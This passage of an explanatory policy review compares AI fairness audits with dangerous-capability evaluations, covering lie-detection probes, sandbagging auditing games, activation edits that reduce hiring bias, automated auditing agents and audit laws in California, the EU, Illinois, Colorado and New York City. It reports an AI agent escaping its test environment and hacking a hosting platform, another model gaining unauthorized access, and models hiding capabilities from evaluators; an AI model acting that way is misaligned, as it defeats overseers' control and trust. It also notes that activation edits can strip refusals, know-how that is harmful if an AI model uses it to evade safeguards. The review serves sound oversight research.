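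These results are for the kind of lie the researchers trained the probes on. On three other kinds, average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When hidden layers were visible, more data slightly lowered average AUROC on these other kinds, perhaps because the probes had overfitted to the original kind.

Two of the unfamiliar kinds used questions from WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, and are the closest these experiments come to a dangerous-capability evaluation. In one, the user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer. In the other, the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, which would let it hide a capability from an evaluator. With full access, the probes scored 0.74 on Qwen but did no better than guessing on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). Word probabilities without any hidden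 layers gave slightly better results on all three models.

These numbers may not apply to real audits, because the fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny classifiers and synthetic data. The probes learned from more than a thousand models whose true gaps the researchers knew, which no auditor of a hiring tool would have. The fairness figures also come from the best of 64 runs, so a single attempt would usually do worse. A better-designed method, however, might achieve more with the same resources. The ranking of resources on the fairness task seems more reliable than the exact numbers, since it follows from the definition of a fairness gap.

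### Compute in a capability evaluation

None of the three tasks measures the most a model can do, and "compute" means something different in tests that do. For compute, Goyal and colleagues counted the probe's parameters. Probes were quick to train; for the lie-detection task, fitting one at one access level took less than half a minute on average on a single graphics processor. In a capability evaluation, the main use of computing is running the model itself through long tasks. Evaluators usually measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

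*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger token budgets can raise models' scores substantially, but the gains varied sharply between benchmarks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found similar variation within cybersecurity. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with both spending and token use. On a defensive test, in which the model investigates an attack, spending more did not meaningfully improve results, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its competitors.

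Even results on the same benchmark can differ. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget made almost no difference to one model's success on Cybench. Nearly all successes came within 2.5 million tokens, and most of the tasks that the tested models could solve came from an easier benchmark. One possible explanation is that extra tokens help a model only on tasks it already has the skills to solve. Either way, scores that level off don't show that elicitation is complete.

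Capability evaluations cost much more per observation than fairness audits because of their large token budgets. Suppose a fairness auditor sends a language model 2,000 test applications and each uses 2,000 tokens. The audit takes four million tokens, less than the total for two attempts at a hacking task with a budget of 2.5 million tokens each. An organization that runs capability evaluations could therefore add a basic bias audit for a small fraction of its computing bill, although it would still have to pay someone to design the applications and interpret the results.

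### How much of the case against black-box audits survives

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. It argues that a model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so a black-box audit depends on the auditor's guesses about which ones matter. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures efficiently by using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. They can also examine the model's internal representations, and fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. Outside-the-box access lets auditors trace a problem to the training data and concentrate on what the company's own tests missed.

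Casper and colleagues apply this argument to fairness as well as to dangerous capabilities, but the new results make it look weak for measuring a fairness gap. They criticize Google for telling EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Google's position is fairly reasonable if the auditor only wants to estimate the difference between two averages and can trust the answers. It is wrong for the manipulation task, where the predictions alone were worthless. Casper and colleagues' argument is also stronger for capability evaluations, because no number of black-box queries can rule out a strategy that nobody tried.

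Goyal and colleagues used probes that read a model's activations. They did not test the techniques on which Casper and colleagues rely most, which are changing the model's weights, using gradients to search for failures and inspecting the training data. The evidence on those techniques comes from auditing games, in which one group of researchers hides something in a model and others try to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, as Goyal and colleagues summarize it, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to black-box access did not. This supports deeper access in general, but because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much each helped. That matters to a bias auditor because a company might be willing to share one and not the other.

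Deep access doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to work out which of five models were hiding abilities. It classified only two correctly, even after it was allowed to train the models.

Companies can give auditors deeper access without handing over the weights, and the arrangements Casper and colleagues suggest would suit either kind of audit. One is an interface that runs the auditor's analysis on the company's servers. In a variant, auditors develop tests on a mock version of the model, then submit them to run on the real one. Another is a secure room at the company's offices, for which Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors as a precedent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts access into levels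 but leaves the question of which risks or methods require the deeper ones to future work. A resource grid for a real capability evaluation would help answer that question.

### A safety tool that reduced hiring bias

White-box access is more valuable in fairness work for fixing a bias than for measuring it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied language models that screen résumés. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal activations represent, and many of its researchers are motivated by AI safety. Samuel Marks works at Anthropic and led the hidden-objective game. A grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, supported Adam Karvonen.

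Karvonen and Marks began with black-box tests. Each model received résumés that differed in the candidate's apparent race or gender, along with one of four instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts like those of earlier studies, the instructions worked and the models showed almost no bias. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The racial gap in interview rates on Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favor of Black candidates. With similar details, three leading commercial models of the time had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across the scenarios, the largest gaps were about 12 points, and any bias favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

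Asking the commercial models to reason before deciding removed the bias, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Safety researchers often propose monitoring a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but reading the reasoning did not help detect the bias here. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

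The tool that succeeded was an edit to the model's activations. It works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on many texts about candidates from each of two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations differ between the groups.
3. Measure where each group's average falls along u, and take the midpoint, b.
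4. While the model screens a résumé, move every activation v to that midpoint along u and leave the rest of it unchanged.

In symbols, with u scaled to length 1, the edited activation is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u is the position of v along the direction. If the average for men is at 2 and the average for women is at −1, the midpoint is 0.5. An activation at 2 moves down by 1.5 and one at −1 moves up by 1.5, so both end up in the same place, and later layers can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

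Karvonen and Marks tried the edit on four open models. It always reduced the gap to less than 2.5 points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group, even though they had found the directions using a separate, synthetic dataset. General ability fell only slightly on three of the models, whose scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The fourth model's score dropped by 3.7.

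The study covered only two races and two genders, and most of its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, so a real hiring process could produce other biases. Black-box queries revealed the bias in the commercial models once the prompts were realistic, but trying the repair on those models would have required access to their internals. Related edits can stop a model from refusing requests, so the same skills help capability evaluators learn what a model can do without its safeguards.

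### Shared software for running tests

Much of the work in either kind of test is routine: sending prompts, recording answers, scoring them and repeating this for another model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built Inspect, a free, open-source framework for this work. According to UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024), the institute developed and ran its own evaluations on Inspect, including tests of cyber capabilities. When a language model graded the answers, staff compared a sample of its grades with human grades when they thought it necessary. A fairness auditor who uses a model to grade answers needs to do the same check separately for each group.

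Inspect Evals is a companion library of ready-made tests that UK AISI created with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* listed coding, mathematics, cybersecurity, safeguards, reasoning and general knowledge as its subjects, but not fairness. UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* page describes tests of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent and whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. The library accepts outside contributions and is still growing. A new version came out on November 23, 2026. In June, UK AISI also released more of the software behind its evaluations.

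Such a framework could technically include fairness tests too. A bias benchmark is a set of questions with a scoring rule, like a virology benchmark, and a test that uses paired job applications would need only an extra step to compare the groups. The framework would be of little use for an audit of past decisions, because that doesn't require running the model.

Automated auditing agents are harder to share. In Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, an auditor language model leads the model under test through an invented scenario, and another model judges the transcript. Petri is mainly meant to find misaligned behavior, such as deception, rather than fairness gaps or dangerous capabilities. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes Petri's main weakness as a lack of realism, since invented scenarios can contain inconsistencies and clues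 that the model is under test. Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem in bias tests, where realistic prompts revealed biases that simple ones missed.

Results from these agents can also depend on how the evaluator sets them up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested whether a Petri auditor would elicit more of the target behavior if it had extra material. With a codebase, it sometimes elicited less, and transcripts of the model's earlier behavior brought no convincing benefit. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares black-box and white-box tools for an automated investigator, runs the investigator 16 times per model with each set of tools to get reliable estimates. A fairness auditor would need many runs too, because random variation between runs could easily look like a difference between groups.

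An auditor could measure bias with Petri by running a scenario twice and changing only the user's sex. But the auditing model chooses each message in response to the previous reply, so the two conversations would soon differ in other ways, and the judge might have biases of its own. A better approach would be to adapt continuation audits, which start from a recording of a real session and have the model carry on from there. This makes the test more realistic and keeps everything up to that point fixed. The published version uses coding sessions, but a fairness auditor could take a recorded hiring session, change only the candidate's name and compare what the model does next.

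## Legal texts: which audit duties and powers cover both kinds of risk

Goyal and colleagues could look inside every model they studied because they had trained it themselves or its weights were public. Someone auditing a commercial system can do so only if the company agrees or is legally required to allow it. A single law could require companies to cooperate with both kinds of audit, but legislators have usually written separate laws on discrimination and catastrophic risk. Two California laws that passed in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, are worded to cover both.

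### California's definition of an audit

The two laws define a covered AI audit in the same way. In the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has for an AI system or model and needs in order to comply with state law. The definition doesn't mention any particular risk, so it could apply to an employer's procedure for catching biased decisions or to a developer's safeguards against weapons misuse.

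AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. A registered auditor must give the client a signed report covering the results, the evidence for them and the audit's limits, including any important gaps in access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove them from the registry, after giving them a chance to fix the problem, and refer them to the Attorney General.

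The independence rules would work equally well for both kinds of audit. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a consultant who designed an employer's bias checks could not audit those checks, and a laboratory that built a developer's safeguards against weapons misuse could not audit those safeguards. A firm may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. The team must together have the necessary expertise, so a firm could put statisticians and biologists on the same job.

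SB 813 adds a more selective tier of AI auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO). The agency designates an auditor as an IVO if it has shown expertise in assessing risk and choosing the right metrics and methods. The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements and designation criteria. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result.

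No company has to hire an IVO, but the law offers an incentive. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit is relevant but not conclusive if it followed "a standard identified under this chapter". A rejected applicant could still win a discrimination suit against an employer with a clean audit, and the victim of an attack could still win against a developer with one. It is unclear which standards would count. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the bill's July version would have created a state commission to write audit standards. The final law has no commission. Under it, the agency must consider existing standards when it decides who qualifies as an IVO, which is a different task from deciding what a good audit must test.

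The definition is neutral, but the process around it favors safety. The agency's working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies and "AI safety experts", but need not include specialists in discrimination. Consumer, labor and civil-society groups appear only on a longer list of those the agency consults as appropriate. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also describes the law as a voluntary framework for assessing potential safety risks. However, the criteria for IVOs concern a system or model "in operation", which describes a hiring tool better than a frontier model awaiting release.

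Neither law gives the auditor a right of access. If a company refuses to show the auditor its training data or its model's internals, the auditor can only record the refusal in the report, which goes to the company.

### Which existing duties the definition reaches

An earlier version of AB 1405 covered only audits required by state statute, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*. California still had no such requirement in July 2026, so under that definition the registry would have had nobody to register at that point. The final definition also includes audits that companies choose to undergo, if the controls being audited are needed to comply with some state law.

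California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. Checking whether a developer follows its framework fits the definition of an audit. SB 53 would not cover bias, because it defines catastrophic risk as a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A biased hiring tool causes harm over many decisions, so it can't meet this definition.

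The fit is looser for fairness. California's civil-rights regulations on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, let courts weigh anti-bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case but don't require employers to do any, so such testing is arguably not "necessary for compliance". The state's privacy regulations on automated decisions are a better candidate. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that these take effect on January 1, 2027 and apply only to businesses that the underlying privacy law covers. Under these regulations, an employer need not let applicants opt out of a hiring tool if, among other conditions, the tool does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on that exception needs some way to check for discrimination, and an audit of its checking process could plausibly count as a covered AI audit.

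Read literally, the definition may leave out the tests themselves. An outsider who calculates an impact ratio from hiring records is measuring outcomes, and one who gives a model virology tasks is measuring ability. Neither is assessing a company's internal controls. An auditor could run either test as part of a controls audit, for example to check the employer's own bias figures. But a company could also satisfy the definition with an audit that only confirms that its staff ran the tests they were supposed to run and recorded the results.

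California's legislators have tried to go further on both kinds of risk, using nearly the same clause each time. The committee's July analysis lists the attempts. A draft of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit, with access to any materials the auditor reasonably needed. AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions in areas such as employment, had similar audit and access requirements and was still pending that month. A draft of SB 503, on biased AI in healthcare, would also have required audits. Legislators removed the audit clauses from SB 53 and SB 503 as the bills moved through the legislature.

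Opponents of these duties often argued that nobody was competent to carry them out. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter that the committee quotes. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards auditors must apply and how to keep auditors independent. AB 1405 supplies some of those rules. If the committee is right, the registry's biggest effect could be to remove one objection to later audit mandates, whether for bias or for catastrophic risk.

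### The EU AI Act's two tracks

Suppose a software company sells European employers a résumé-screening tool built on a frontier model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies the tool as a high-risk system because employers use it in hiring. The Act classifies the model separately, as a general-purpose model, and presumes that it poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

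The company selling the tool will have to examine its training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and logs, and complete a conformity assessment, which checks the tool against the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the company will do that assessment itself, with no outside auditor. National authorities will then be able to demand its documents and datasets, and in limited circumstances its source code. None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties. They will start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

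The rules for the model's developer already apply. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations or appoint independent experts to run them, and require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses or breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules give capability evaluators much stronger legal backing than the California laws do.

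A fairness auditor might be able to use the same legal basis, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights as well as on public health and security, and its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination. However, the Code of Practice that most large developers use to show compliance names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider whether the model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but a developer that decides it doesn't can comply without a bias audit. The Code also calls for independent external evaluations in many cases, and these will presumably focus mostly on the four named risks.

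The Commission's first known use of its powers concerns security. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

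The Commission could open a formal investigation in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Act may not apply, as *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

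A broad reading of the research exemption would weaken capability evaluations more than it would weaken fairness audits, because a developer can most easily call its work research before it releases a model.

### Audits and researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already puts discrimination and threats to public security into the same compulsory audit. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, their providers must assess the systemic risks of their services, including their algorithms. These risks include illegal content and negative effects on non-discrimination, public security and public health.

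An independent firm then audits the platform's compliance at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The platform must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The auditors can't have sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and their fee can't depend on the result. The platform must publish the report. The Commission can fine the platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024.

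These audits are a limited check on the listed risks. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform met its obligations, including its duty to assess risks properly. An auditor can reach that opinion by reviewing the platform's risk assessment, without measuring gaps between groups or testing what a chatbot will help a user do. The Act also covers a language model only when it is part of a large platform or search engine.

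The Act also lets outside researchers obtain a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, once a national regulator has vetted them. The access right covers the same broad list of risks, so they can study biased job advertisements or threats to public security. This is outside-the-box access, and it suits fairness work better than capability testing. A researcher can calculate a gap between groups directly from logs of who saw which advertisement, but can't learn the most a model can do from logs of its past conversations. In December 2025 the Commission fined the platform X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which a separate rule in the Act covers.

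### Illinois audits frontier developers

Illinois has gone further than California on catastrophic risk. 葉 (2026) reports in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* that Governor J.B. Pritzker has signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires yearly independent audits. The audit duty begins in 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

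According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the developer must publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risk, much as in California, and must then hire a third party to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. The auditors get all the materials they reasonably need. They must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, explain their methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The state's Attorney General and emergency management agency can see the full reports, while the public gets a high-level summary.

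This is an audit of compliance, so it doesn't necessarily include a dangerous-capability evaluation. If a framework promises to test for biological risk before each release, the auditor can check that the tests took place and led to the promised safeguards. Whether the auditor should also rerun the tests or judge their quality will depend on how the profession interprets "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Those standards are hard to identify for capability evaluations, because there is still no agreed way to show that elicitation is complete. A developer with an undemanding framework could also comply with it easily.

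Illinois also regulates bias in hiring. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor to check for such effects, although the state's frontier law does require an audit. An Illinois fairness auditor can't rely on the access rights in the frontier law, because they cover only materials needed to check compliance with that law.

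### Colorado replaces its law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, and replaced it with SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The 2024 law, which never took effect, was expected to give Colorado the strongest fairness rules of any state. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and users of high-risk systems to complete regular impact assessments.

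The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare. Developers must tell the organizations using a tool what it is for, what its known limits are and what categories of data they trained it on. Those organizations must keep records and notify people before using the tool. After an unfavorable decision, they have 30 days to explain it and the tool's role in it, and to tell the person how to request human review. The duties listed here do not include an independent audit.

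These duties help an individual contest a decision more than they help an auditor find a pattern. A rejected applicant can learn why the tool gave her a low score, but calculating an impact ratio requires the records of everyone who applied. The law gives individuals no right to sue for violations, so that calculation will most likely fall to the Attorney General. Until 2030, companies also get 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

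SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but it may have little force at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that the Attorney General has only promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and any obligations. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI sued in April over the earlier law. It is not clear how that would affect its replacement, SB 26-189, which in late October the state was still preparing to put into force.

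The table compares the main laws. Only the Illinois law and the Digital Services Act combine a mandatory outside audit with a right of access for the auditor.

| Law | Scope and trigger | Who audits or evaluates | Access | Penalty or legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law, from 2029 | Registered auditors | Whatever the client agrees to | Removal from the registry and referral for enforcement |
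| California SB 813 | Any AI system or model, if the company chooses | IVOs, once the state designates some | Whatever the client agrees to | An audit that follows an identified standard is relevant in court, not conclusive |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Uses such as hiring, from December 2027 | Usually the provider itself, subject to checks by national authorities | Documents and datasets for authorities, sometimes source code | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
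| EU AI Act, systemic risk | The most capable general-purpose models, now | The developer, and the Commission or its experts | The model and source code for the Commission | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with 45 million EU users, now | An independent firm, yearly | All relevant data and premises | Fines of up to 6% of turnover |
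| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue, from 2028 | An independent third party, yearly | All materials reasonably necessary | State officials can obtain the full report |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Tools that materially influence important decisions, from January 2027 | No audit duty | No access right for auditors | Enforcement by the Attorney General |

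### What federal pre-emption would do to each side

Members of Congress have proposed overriding state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. The proposals would affect fairness audits and dangerous-capability evaluations differently. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

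That phrase seems to cover both Illinois's audit duty and SB 53. But the draft would replace them with federal audits. According to the Assembly committee, large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year to verify their compliance and assess their risk management. They would have to give it access to unredacted materials, records and staff, and the federal body that licensed the IVOs could refer problems to the Attorney General. For catastrophic risk, this could improve on Illinois's yearly audit if the federal government licenses capable auditors and acts on what they find. At least one safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

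The House draft would probably weaken fairness laws less, but it wouldn't add to them. Most of Colorado's duties fall on organizations that use AI to make decisions, as do those in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools. Laws about use don't obviously target development, although companies could argue that Colorado's documentation duties for developers do. If a court agreed, the federal audits wouldn't fill the gap, because they would concentrate on frontier developers' risk frameworks.

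Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, the bill could replace state and city rules on hiring tools with federal powers that address a different risk. General discrimination statutes would be less likely to be overridden, because they apply to an employer's decisions whether or not it uses AI. The talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

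The executive branch has put pressure on fairness laws without waiting for Congress. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. The order can't pre-empt a state law by itself. But through the order and the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion against disparate impact, federal officials are attacking the legal basis of fairness audits while members of both parties in Congress are drafting legislation on audits for catastrophic risk.

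Pre-emption could also undermine the California laws indirectly. AB 1405 and SB 813 regulate auditors rather than model development, so they might survive the House draft. But they define a covered AI audit in terms of compliance with state law. If Congress suspended SB 53, an auditor could no longer assess the controls a frontier developer needs to comply with it, and the registry would lose its clearest use.

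### Whether a shared clause has produced a shared audit

The Digital Services Act has produced audits of platforms that nominally cover both discrimination and public security. No law written for AI has produced audits that cover both. Neither of California's two laws is in operation yet, and the AI Act's broad definition of systemic risk has so far led to questions about hacking.

Legislation on AI audits may advance quickly in 2027, but the audits themselves will take longer. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". However, California doesn't have to publish its criteria for IVOs until 2028, Illinois's duty starts the same year, and compulsory registration in California starts in 2029. An IVO's first report to the state is due no sooner than 12 months after its designation.

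Once audits under these laws begin, the easiest to combine will probably be those covering the same risk in two states. Illinois's frontier law largely mirrors California's, so one team could examine a developer's framework once and report under both. SB 813 encourages this by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for substantially similar requirements. A developer's Illinois report would be of little use in a fairness audit of a hiring tool, which has a different client, different records and a different legal test.

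Proposals for new duties also tend to treat the two kinds of risk separately. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory third-party testing of the most powerful models for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The accompanying Anthropic framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, would give evaluators access to the company's unredacted risk report and its most capable models, and leave them largely free to publish criticism. Because these terms aren't specific to catastrophic risk, a legislature could adopt them in a law on hiring tools, replacing the risk report with applicant records. Fairness auditors would then have far better access than they get in Colorado.

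A single body could also write the rules for both kinds of risk, as the commission in the earlier version of SB 813 was meant to do. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the commission's seven members could not have the expertise to evaluate standards for healthcare, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. The objection is reasonable when one group would decide both how to measure bias and how to test for biological risk. It applies much less to common rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and disclosure of gaps in access, which make up most of AB 1405.

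Accounting firms may be the first to sell both kinds of audit. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and they already know how to audit internal controls. They would still need to bring in statisticians, biologists and security specialists to test a hiring tool or a frontier model itself.

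## Compliance studies: what happened when New York City required bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023, giving researchers more than three years to study how employers, auditors and officials respond to an audit mandate for AI. The law deals only with fairness, but it has four weaknesses that could also appear in audit laws for frontier developers: employers decide whether it covers them, auditors depend on others for data, bad results have no set consequence, and enforcement relies on complaints.

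### What Local Law 144 requires

The City Council passed the law in 2021. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces it, proposed two versions of its rules before adopting a third. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice.

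The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this standard if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other factors, including human judgment. Because coverage depends on how the tool is used, two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

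The auditor must be a third party with no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but doesn't need a license. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median instead of the selection rate. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. It doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

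The employer posts a summary of the audit on its website. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. The law doesn't specify whether violations accumulate by tool, applicant or job posting. It also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.30 complies with Local Law 144 by publishing that number, although the employer could still lose a discrimination case.

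### Employers decide whether the law covers them

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined applicant might. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

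These figures don't establish how many employers broke the law, because an employer with no posted audit might not use a covered tool, might still be looking for an auditor, or might be hiding an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider can't tell whether an employer is violating the law or is exempt from it. The share of covered employers that posted the required audit could be anywhere from about 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, to 100%, if only the 18 that posted audits did, and website checks can't narrow that range. The students also couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

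Of the 26 employers that responded to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Many said the definition left too much open to interpretation. Interviewees who knew how officials had drafted the rules said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result.

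Illinois's 2026 law on frontier developers mostly avoids this problem. It uses annual revenue to decide which developers need an audit, and there are few enough large developers that officials should notice if one doesn't file. But the developer still writes the safety framework that the auditor checks, so it keeps some control over how demanding the audit is. California's SB 813 gives companies even more discretion than New York City's law does, because its audits are voluntary.

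### Auditors depend on clients and vendors for data

Most employers lease their hiring tools, so the vendor often has the data an auditor needs. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit, partly because many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were reluctant to release data and that non-disclosure agreements got in the way. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get enough data for a proper audit.

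Many employers had never recorded applicants' sex or race. A tool can still infer these from other details in an application, so the employers who argued that the missing data made bias impossible were wrong. Auditors often guessed sex and race from names, although the city's rules prohibit it. One company without data on sex assumed that women made up half of the applicants and half of those selected, which makes the impact ratio 1 whatever the tool does.

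Missing data is also a problem in the published audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, the researchers calculated how far each group's selection rate would move if all the unknown applicants belonged to that group. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x applicants are unknown, the rate lies between these limits:

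s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

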